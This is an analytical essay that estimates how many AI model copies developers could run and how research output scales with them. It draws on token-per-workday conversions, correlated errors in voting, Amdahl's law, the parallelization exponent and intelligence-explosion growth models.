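Some older estimates compared computers with brains instead. If a human brain does 10^15 operations per second, 10^25 operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers, or 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's median. (Epoch AI describes the gap as about 500-fold, which doesn't fit its own figures.) Nobody knows how many operations a brain does, though, and there is little reason to expect an AI to need the same number. Counting the tokens a model uses on real tasks seems a better method, provided the model succeeds at them.

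In September 2026, Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate for AI researchers. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day and a researcher's daily work at 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. A tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, which they summarize as "at least millions of top human researchers". They follow Epoch AI's method, so the rough agreement between the two estimates isn't independent evidence.

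The figure for a researcher's day may be too low. It is the average number of tokens that models wrote during runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks, which may not be enough to match a day's work by a good researcher. If a model needs ten times as many tokens to do equally good work, the 20 million researchers become 2 million, which is already the bottom of the range.

The largest numbers come from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's summary of his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, automated AI research could soon mean "billions of AI agents" that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports from the second lecture that Christiano thinks there could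 be billions of such systems in four years, if progress since 2018 is any guide. His figure is for the whole world, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates for one developer.

Whether billions of copies are plausible depends on how developers use their efficiency gains. If one developer starts with the 2.2 million fast copies that OpenAI could have run in 2025, and only its stock of chips grows, by 2.5 times a year, it will have about 86 million fast copies after four years. A dozen such developers could together run a billion.

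But models of a given ability also need less computing power to run over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that this efficiency improves about tenfold a year. Multiplying that by the growth in computing power, it estimates that the "AI population" grows 25-fold a year. At that rate, the same developer would be able to run more than a billion fast copies within two years.

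The tenfold figure rests largely on prices. A model slightly better than GPT-3.5 cost about 1/500 as much per token as GPT-3.5 had less than three years earlier. More recent measurements are, if anything, higher. *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper hardware, as Chan and colleagues note. Prices also include profit margins, which can shrink without efficiency improving. Multiplying the whole fall by the growth in computing power therefore probably overstates how fast the number of copies can grow.

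The 25-fold growth applies only to copies whose ability stays the same. A developer can use its gains to run more copies of last year's model or to build a better one, and developers have tended to put a good deal of them into better models. Christiano's forecast requires systems both far more numerous and far more capable than today's. That could happen, especially if AI speeds up its own development as he expects, but the price trend alone isn't enough to show that it will.

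### From copies to human-equivalents

The number of people the copies would match depends on their number, their speed and how many tokens are taken to equal one person's working day. The 5 million copies in the illustration, running day and night at 10 tokens per second each, write 4.3 trillion tokens a day. The table converts this total into a number of people using the published figures for one person's working day.

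| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per person per day | Human-equivalents of 5 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 18 million |
| Model runs of up to eight hours on AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 8.6 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, fewest tokens (Epoch AI) | 800,000 | 5.4 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, most tokens (Epoch AI) | 8 million | 540,000 |

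One copy could thus do the work of nearly four people or about a tenth of the work of one. A copy running at about human speed can do more work than one person partly because it works 24 hours a day instead of eight.

All four rows also assume that the copy can do the job. A model that writes 500,000 tokens about a research problem and gets nowhere has used up a researcher's daily allowance of tokens without doing any of the researcher's work. Chan and colleagues say that their estimate applies only once AI systems have reached expert level in AI research, and only if they then cost about as much to run as today's systems. It is a reasonable estimate of what would follow from expert-level AI. But it would be circular to cite "20 million top researchers" as evidence that a developer has reached a milestone such as the superhuman AI researcher, because the conversion assumes the ability that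 the milestone is supposed to test.

One developer could still run many copies even if each needed far more compute than assumed. If an expert-level model had ten times as many active parameters and needed ten times as many tokens for a day's work, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of all the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. The original estimate would have to be 2,000 times too high for the AI workforce to be that small. So if copies do reach expert level, a shortage of them is unlikely to be the main obstacle, even allowing for long contexts and customer demand.

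If the copies aren't capable enough, running more of them may not make up the difference. Counting human-equivalents assumes that research effort adds up, so that enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this view some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and it's hard to disagree. Chan and colleagues also allow that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

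Tadepalli instead separates efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Adding copies is like raising efficiency, because it increases the supply of AI labour without adding to the list of tasks that AI can perform. People must still do the remaining tasks, and research needs all of them. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even an unlimited number of copies can raise research effort by a factor of at most

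(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, copies that can do half the tasks could raise research effort about sixfold at most, whether there were a million of them or a billion. Copies that can do 90% of the tasks could raise it more than 300-fold, given enough computing power.

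## How able must one copy be before more copies help?

If someone can reliably recognize a right answer, more copies help as soon as one copy has any chance of finding it. Suppose that each copy tries the whole task separately and succeeds with probability p. All k copies fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A thousand copies have a 63% chance of at least one success if each copy succeeds once in a thousand tries, but only a 0.1% chance if each succeeds once in a million. If a copy can't succeed at all, the group's chance is zero however many copies it has.

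When each copy has a small chance p of succeeding, about 0.7/p copies are needed for an even chance that at least one succeeds. That is 700 copies if p is one in a thousand, 700,000 if it is one in a million, and 700 billion if it is one in a trillion. A large developer could afford 700,000 copies if the attempts were short. A model whose chance is ten times higher needs only a tenth as many copies, so a developer can make up for a weaker model by running more copies, as long as p is above zero and it can afford them.

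All this assumes that someone can pick out the success from the failures and that the copies fail independently.

### Recognizing the right answer

A mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean comes close to the ideal, because a program checks every step. If 999 of 1,000 copies write bad proofs, their work wastes money, but the program can still identify the good one. People only have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

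A research direction is much harder to check, because its value may show only after months of work. Suppose a thousand copies each propose a direction, only one proposal is good, and the laboratory has enough computing power to try 20. If it picks 20 at random, it has a 2% chance of trying the good one. To do better, it needs a judge with research taste, and adding more copies that lack taste doesn't provide one.

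Many tasks have a check that lets some wrong answers through. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and the check accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. A thousand copies will produce, on average, one right answer and about ten wrong ones that pass. A developer who picks one of these at random will be right about 9% of the time. Running a million copies won't improve that, because the right and wrong answers that pass increase in the same proportion. If the check accepted only one wrong answer in 100,000, a thousand copies would give the developer about a 63% chance of getting a right answer.

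A group with no outside check can vote, but each copy must then be far more able, because the right answer has to be more common than any single wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, if 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result about juries in 1785.

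*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) shows that voting can miss right answers. Nitarach entered AIMO 3, a competition that allows five hours and one chip for 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. His system made up to eight attempts at each problem with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and chose an answer by weighted vote. It solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. According to the competition's hosts, the same model found the right answer to about 45.5 problems when given 20 attempts at each, and to about 49 when given 100. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that lost the vote. Some of it must come from comparing eight attempts with 20, but the hosts' figures suggest that the model could find nearly every answer with enough attempts.

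### Problems that every copy fails

A model can have an average success rate above zero and still have no chance of solving some problems. Suppose its chance is 0.002 on each problem in half of a set and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.001. If its chance were 0.001 on every problem, a thousand copies would have a 63% probability of solving a randomly chosen one. Here the probability is only 43%, and no number of copies can raise it above 50%.

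The average score of single attempts doesn't distinguish these cases, so a developer has to run many attempts and see whether the success rate stops rising. At AIMO 3 it kept rising almost to the maximum. That is encouraging, but competition problems have known solutions that talented students can find, which isn't guaranteed for open research problems.

Copies of one model are especially likely to fail on the same problems because they all learned the same things from the same data, whereas two students stuck on an exam question may have read different books.

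### How often do copies make the same mistake?

Repeated answers from one model often agree even when they are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of the full gpt-4.1 model's results on this test, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though the participants had written their own prompts.

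The multiple-choice format explains some of this agreement. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them, so the model had partly been choosing a letter. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, only 46% of the model's answers agreed on average. Wrong answers are easier to outvote when they are scattered like this. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys. Ding's main experiment didn't include models trained to reason at length.

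Copies of the same model can agree almost completely. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models voted on behalf of people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Five runs misrepresented the worst-served group about as often as one run did.

Researchers often summarize shared errors as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two copies fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The result of a vote among n copies is then only about as steady as a vote among

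n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between copies of Qwen-2.5-32B on medical diagnosis. No number of those copies would be worth more than about one and a half independent voters.

The formula describes how much a vote's result varies, which is not quite how often it is right. If each copy is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, a large enough vote will still reach the right answer. On questions that mislead most of the copies, the vote will fail however many are added. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on the votes of 28 models on four tasks, adds that shared errors can change how large a majority a committee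 should require, particularly if wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. If a reliable check replaces the vote, one copy with the right answer is enough, even when the others are wrong.

### Do different prompts, roles or models help?

Giving the copies different personas seems to make their errors only slightly less correlated. In *Social Chain of Thought*, it lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.65, which raises the number of independent voters the copies can equal from at most 1.45 to at most 1.54. The change was even smaller for a second model, Gemma-4.

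Telling a copy to be skeptical may do more to make its errors differ from those of other copies. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes one model playing a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the expert's but only 0.52 with the skeptic's, and the latter fell to 0.29 on one set of claims. The advocate and the expert could still outvote the skeptic when the skeptic was right.

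Nitarach gave the eight copies different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. His three mixtures of strategies scored 40, 40 and 38. Runs with identical prompts averaged 39.3 and ranged from 34 to 42, so there was no sign that mixing strategies helped. He explains this by saying that the copies' errors were already uncorrelated, but his evidence doesn't support that. His formula gives a correlation of −1/(N − 1) for N attempts at a problem, whatever the answers were.

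Small models may gain more from variety. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Giving the agents different personas raised the accuracy of their votes on school mathematics and science questions by 1 to 6 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also report that two agents with different configurations could match or beat 16 identical ones. A small, varied group may therefore provide much of the benefit of a large group of identical copies.

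Combining models from different developers should work better still, but the results are modest. *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) compares a mixed pool of image-reading models to single models that each play three roles. The mixed pool scored 72.4% and the best single model 70.2%, a small gap on a test of 500 questions. The two systems also organized their discussions differently.

Models from different developers still share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would score over 99% by voting.

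Some pairs of models are more independent than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how alike two models were by compressing together their answers to unrelated questions, since shared patterns make the combined text compress further. After a correction for chance, the most different pairs shared about half as many wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance would produce.

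*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate two models are, the more often they agree when both are wrong. So the strongest models, which a developer would most like to combine, will presumably make fewer mistakes but may also be among the least independent.

### Can numbers replace quality?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that today's kind of model will make great discoveries, however many copies are run. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he predicts that current trends will lead to "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a country of geniuses. He was an excellent student but, to his surprise, a mediocre researcher, because he was good at predicting the answers his teachers wanted and bad at questioning what they had taught him. He thinks AI developers are making the same kind of student. Their hardest tests consist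 of questions with known answers, while a discovery like Copernicus's required asking whether everyone else was wrong.

In terms of the formula, Wolf expects p to be near zero for the discoveries that matter most. Voting would make this worse, because if one copy in ten thousand questioned the textbook, the other 9,999 would outvote it.

Amodei and Wolf both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei expects many more researchers to make many more discoveries of that kind, but Wolf points out that about 25 years passed between the discovery of CRISPR in bacteria and the proposal to edit genes with it. Wolf thinks the field lacked the idea of using a familiar thing for a different purpose, and that more researchers who took the existing view for granted would not have supplied it. Amodei could reply that more independent attempts should produce more unusual ideas. Both could be right about different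 discoveries, and nobody has measured p for either kind.

The futurist Ramez Naam notes that Amodei's premise includes the intelligence of each mind. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that adding agents brings steeply diminishing returns for solving harder ones.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations hardly tests Wolf's claim, because OpenAI's staff chose the problem. Wolf expected AI to produce impressive proofs soon, and he regards a proof as an answer to someone else's question. He says the same of move 37, a famous move by a Go-playing AI, since the equivalent of an Einstein-level discovery would be to invent Go. But a lot of valuable research consists of answering questions that people have already asked, so copies that never asked a new question could still do much of a laboratory's work.

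Evans and colleagues defend the opposite view, that intelligence grows mainly through social organization. They write that a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was. They also cite an experiment on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned to simulate arguments between different points of view even though developers rewarded them only for right answers. Strengthening these arguments made the models more accurate. On this view, developers should put as much work into courts, markets and other institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

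This is a serious objection to using the formula for independent attempts, because an organized group doesn't just repeat the whole task. MAKER, for example, gave each copy only one small move. Developers may also have much to learn about organizing agents. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most groups still depended on handwritten instructions about who does what, and expected developers to train models to coordinate instead. Avalon-M1 is one such model, though most of its company's advantage came from writing more tokens.

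Petter Holme replies to Evans and colleagues in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can also become stupid, and that growing academic investment has brought diminishing returns. The forces that make groups smarter and those that make them stupider might roughly cancel out. He thinks researchers should find out which are stronger among AI agents before drawing analogies with human society.

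The analogy seems weakest where a project needs a single difficult insight. Each scribe could already do his own bookkeeping, so the system only had to combine the results. Copies of a model also start with the same knowledge and blind spots, unlike the members of a human society, who have different experiences. And if a reasoning model already simulates a debate in its reasoning, a debate between copies may add less than it would for people.

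### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely considered the best chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet team three years before Kasparov played one, so a large vote alone was not enough to trouble a world champion. For Kasparov's game, the organizers recruited four young analysts to recommend moves, opened a discussion forum and gave the team about a day and a half for each reply. One analyst, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of variations and updated it with suggestions and refutations from the forum. She found the team's tenth move, which nobody had played in a recorded game and which made the position much harder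 for Kasparov. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

Evans and colleagues could fairly credit organization for this, though Naam could reply that much of the strength came from a few excellent players. The team's best 18th move, for example, came from the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who had begun corresponding with Krush. But weaker players also helped by checking lines with chess programs, and on the 19th move the forum found a flaw in the analysis of a group of Russian grandmasters.

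The vote was good at removing scattered mistakes. On the 46th move, 9% of voters chose a move that would have lost the game, and the rest outvoted them. But the vote didn't protect against mistakes that the team's leaders shared. On the 54th move, Krush and others on the forum recommended giving up a pawn, and the voters agreed. Later computer analysis showed that this turned a drawn position into a lost one. The voters had passed over a move recommended by another analyst, Étienne Bacrot, that would have held the draw.

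One game can't settle the dispute. Kasparov was reading the team's forum, and nobody knows how Khalifman would have done alone with the same time and computers. The team was also far more varied than copies of one model would be. Fifty thousand copies of Krush might well have found the tenth move, but they wouldn't have had Bacrot to disagree with them on the 54th.

### When one weak step ruins the whole

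In a long project, as in that game, one bad step can undo all the good ones. MAKER settles every move by a vote to guard against this.

More copies can help enormously if the group can check each step before taking the next. If a project has ten steps and a copy gets each step right one time in ten, it will complete the whole project once in 10 billion attempts. About 7 billion copies working separately would have an even chance that at least one succeeds. If the group instead checked the results after each step, 50 attempts per step, or 500 in total, would give it a 95% chance of completing the project.

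If no copy can do one of the ten steps, both arrangements fail. The group also does badly if it can do every step but can't check one of them until the end, such as choosing a research direction. It then has to guess at that step, and its chance of success falls from 95% to just under 10%. Adding copies to the other nine steps can't raise the chance above 10%. Following ten independent guesses to the end would raise it to about 63%, but would take roughly ten times as much work. A better copy that chose the right direction half the time would raise it to about 48% with no extra work.

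## How does research output grow with the number of copies?

Doubling the number of copies working on research usually less than doubles the rate of progress. A car factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make twice as many cars by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm add only one algorithm to what the world knows. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

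### Three models of diminishing returns

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, applies to work of which some part has to happen in sequence. If that part is a share s of the whole, N copies finish faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project takes one copy 100 days, and 5 of those days are spent on steps that must be done one after another. Twenty copies could share the other 95 days' work and finish in just under 10 days, about ten times faster. With 10,000 copies, the project would still take slightly more than 5 days, and no number of copies could make it more than 20 times faster.

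In ordinary software work, a person often does the sequential part. Dr. Web's *Parallele KI-Agenten* reports that Addy Osmani, a developer at Google, applies Amdahl's law to programmers who run several coding agents at once. Starting another agent takes one sentence, but somebody still has to judge its code and merge it with the rest, and that person reads no faster with eight agents than with one. Osmani thinks most developers can properly supervise only a handful. A laboratory that automated its reviewing would no longer have to wait for human reviewers, but it would still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

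Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, drew attention to the time that communication takes. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 10,000 form about 50 million. If every member had to spend 1% of its time on each colleague, a group of 50 would do as much work as about 25 members who spent no time communicating. Much larger groups would do less, and a group of 101 would have no time left for other work.

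Real groups avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If 10,000 agents report only to a coordinator, they need 10,000 links instead of 50 million, but the coordinator has to read all the reports and so becomes the sequential step in Amdahl's law. Communication should be easier for copies than for people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same weights and context as the others, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Easy communication doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports on a flag-guessing game in which groups of more than 16 agents tended to split into opposing camps.

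Economists usually summarize these losses with a parallelization exponent, λ, also known as the "stepping on toes" parameter. The effective research input of N workers is taken to be N^λ. At λ = 1 there is no loss. At λ = 0.5, 10,000 copies provide 100 times the research input of one copy, and at λ = 0.7, about 630 times. To double the input, a developer needs four times as many copies at λ = 0.5 and about 2.7 times as many at λ = 0.7.

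The table gives each group's output as a multiple of what one copy does, with the number of possible links in the last column.

| Copies | Amdahl's law, 5% sequential | N^λ at λ = 0.5 | N^λ at λ = 0.7 | Possible links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 45 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 25 | 4,950 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 630 | About 50 million |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 1,000 | 15,800 | About 500 billion |

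Amdahl's law puts a ceiling on output, unlike the economists' rule, but tests on small groups may not reveal which applies. With 5% sequential work, Amdahl's law gives a higher output than the economists' rule with λ = 0.5 for every group of 2 to 360 copies. Someone who tested 10 agents and then 100 could easily conclude that a project scales well when its output was about to level off.

### Ten copies or one fast copy?

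Running one copy ten times faster provides more research input than running ten copies at the original speed. At λ = 0.5, ten copies provide 3.2 times the research input of one, whereas the faster copy provides 10 times. The faster copy can use the result of each step in the next. Ten copies that start together can't yet learn from each other's results, and some will probably try the same idea.

If every member of a group works s times faster, the group finishes everything s times sooner, so its research input per day is s × N^λ. Suppose a developer can use its chips to run either 10,000 copies at 10 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 100 tokens per second. Both groups write 100,000 tokens per second, but at λ = 0.5 the smaller, faster group provides about 3.2 times as much research input. In practice, running copies faster uses chips less efficiently. But even if the developer could run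 only 100 fast copies, which would write a tenth as many tokens in total, they would provide as much research input as the 10,000 slow ones.

A total in human-equivalents combines number and speed, so it doesn't show this difference. Twenty million copies at human speed and 200,000 copies at 100 times human speed both count as 20 million researchers. At λ = 0.5, the second group would do ten times as much research as the first.

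Thinking faster doesn't help a copy while it waits for something else, such as the end of a three-month training run.

### How large is λ?

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT‑5.6 Sol agents, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He considers this very similar to economists' estimates for teams of people. To finish in a tenth of the time one agent takes, a group needs 100 agents if λ is 0.5 and about 27 if λ is 0.7.

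For a single task, λ follows from finishing times. If N agents finish k times sooner than one agent, with equally good results, then

λ = log k / log N

The olympiad-proof test that Zarov and colleagues ran on Avalon-M1 gives a rough estimate of λ. Their nine-member company finished each problem 2.75 times faster than a single agent that wrote about as many tokens and scored almost the same, so λ ≈ 0.46. Most of the shortfall from a ninefold speedup probably came from agents waiting, since nine agents writing without a break would have produced about three times as many tokens as the company did in that time.

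That is only one test of one model, and both the test and Ord's range concern how quickly a group finishes its work. A whole field may lose less efficiency as it grows, because its members can spread out over many projects. Understanding AI suggests that λ might be higher for AI research in particular, since teams of agents seem to help most on long tasks whose progress they can check along the way.

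Chan and colleagues use a much higher figure for human AI researchers. They take it from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated returns to research in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates average λ = 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would make software progress about 2.6 times as fast. Taken literally, this means that each new researcher in these fields made the others more productive.

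This is hard to believe as a general rule. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different people who had published papers in a field, which is only a rough guide to how much work they did. The computing power available to researchers also grew rapidly over the same period. If some of the progress came from better chips, a calculation based on the number of researchers will overstate the researchers' contribution.

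Even Ord's lower values of λ would make a large automated workforce very productive if nothing else limited it. A laboratory that went from 2,000 researchers to the equivalent of 20 million would have 10,000 times as many workers and between 100 and 630 times the research input. But Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, doesn't think they will speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up, Understanding AI reports. If λ is anywhere near Ord's range, other things must explain the gap between these figures, such as the wait for experiments or copies that can't yet do a researcher's whole job.

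### When research output creates more researchers

AI research differs from most other research because its results can increase the number of researchers. If a discovery halves the computing power each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much the extra copies contribute and how much harder the next discovery is.

Chan and colleagues represent the quality of AI software by a single number, A, and model its growth as

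dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is effective research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a workforce of fixed size achieves smaller percentage improvements as A rises. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

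The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. Over time, each doubling of the workforce supports r doublings of software quality. If r is above 1, this improvement is more than enough to double the workforce again, and each round takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, progress slows, even though AI is doing all the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper by Ord, uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which must also exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.

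Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. These estimates suggest that progress is more likely to accelerate than to fade, but the intervals for two of the fields are also compatible with fading.

With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months, roughly how long training efficiency has recently taken to double. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and progress would by then be ten times faster than at the start.

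The true value of r could be higher or lower than estimated. Some software improvements work well only with a lot of computing power, so r may be lower when the stock of chips stops growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools. These estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of copies depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one.

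Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that if A only measures how cheaply copies run, equations like this describe an explosion of labour, in which the researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent. He sees such a model as something like a lower bound, since a developer could also use its automated researchers to make the next generation smarter.

### Do more copies make a group smarter or only faster?

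Naam, who doubts that extra agents help much with harder problems, ranks diminishing returns by severity. If output grows as the number of copies to the power of 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many copies. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1, 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in copies adds the same amount, perhaps five points on a test. In the worst case, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may eventually stop.

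Naam thinks the clearest experiments on large groups show logarithmic or weaker gains on hard problems. If AI research had the same returns, the feedback loop would fail. If software improved a thousandfold and the number of copies grew from a thousand to a million, the logarithm of that number would only double, from 3 to 6. But with β close to 1, each further 1% improvement would be about a thousand times harder. Progress would slow drastically, and a smaller β would only delay this.

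He contrasts these results with the growth assumptions of Chan and colleagues, whose λ of 1.40 does imply, as he says, that software progress runs 2.6 times faster whenever research labour doubles. That value is a weak point in their worked example, because it is far above anything groups of agents have shown. But for progress to accelerate, λ must be greater than β but need not be above 1, and an error in λ may come with a matching error in β.

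Suppose λ is 0.6, the middle of Ord's range, for both people and AI. To fit the same historical record, β would have to be lower in roughly the same proportion, at about 0.43. The ratio r would still be about 1.4 and progress would still accelerate, but becoming ten times faster would take about three years instead of 17 months.

Suppose that λ was 1.40 for human researchers but is only 0.6 for copies of a model. Then β stays at 1.01, r falls to about 0.6, and progress fades. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether copies lose more from working in parallel than past human researchers did. Ord's comparison with human teams suggests that they lose about the same, which supports Chan and colleagues' conclusion more than their timetable.

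Naam's argument is about steeper losses than either of these cases. Its main weakness is that it relies on test scores, which are a poor measure of research output. A score can't go above 100%, so a curve of scores must eventually flatten, even if the group could do ever more work. Chan and colleagues' λ concerns the rate at which software improves, which has no such built-in limit.

The other reply to Naam, which Understanding AI makes, is that saving time on AI research can lead to more capable models. A group of agents that runs experiments on how to train better models makes the next model smarter without getting smarter itself. If a hundred agents take three months to do research that would have taken one agent two years, the developer can start training the next model 21 months earlier. That model may solve problems that no number of copies of the old one could.

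This reply works as long as the old copies can do the research that leads to the new model. Naam suspects that self-sustaining progress will need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and that agents working in parallel are much better at searching known options than at finding new ideas. He also cites OpenAI's figures, which show 124 times as many tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments were the right measure of output, the exponent would be about 0.1. But a laboratory can't run more experiments than its chips allow, so the figures may reflect a shortage of computing power more than of ideas.

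### Could λ stay the same for a million copies?

Nearly all these calculations assume that λ stays constant as the group grows. Trammell thinks this can't be right for a very large workforce. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. But if effective input were N^λ with a constant λ, a large enough team could finish in any amount of time, however short.

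He proposes that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. Examples of this technology include a simulator of the factory, which would let many teams test their ideas at once, and software for coordinating groups of agents. At any moment, the technology limits how many researchers a project can use, but further research can raise that limit.

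If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the general level of technology, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Past growth rates can't show which case applies if, as Trammell thinks, a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit.

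Replacing people with copies might raise the ceiling a lot in a single step, because copies are much easier to brief, but their similarity could lower it again. Trammell thinks that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make copies more varied than any human team, though copies are currently much less varied than human teams.

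Researchers can't test every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to choose which models to test, and good choices depend on earlier results.

Trammell's proposed experiment would give ever larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could see when extra agents begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

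### Experiments, training runs and feedback

Adding more copies doesn't add more chips for testing their ideas. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, a million automated researchers could choose better experiments and make fewer coding mistakes, but they couldn't run more than 100. The researchers would also take up chips that could have run experiments.

How serious this is depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results for large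 models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. Nobody has good enough data to know which effect will be larger.

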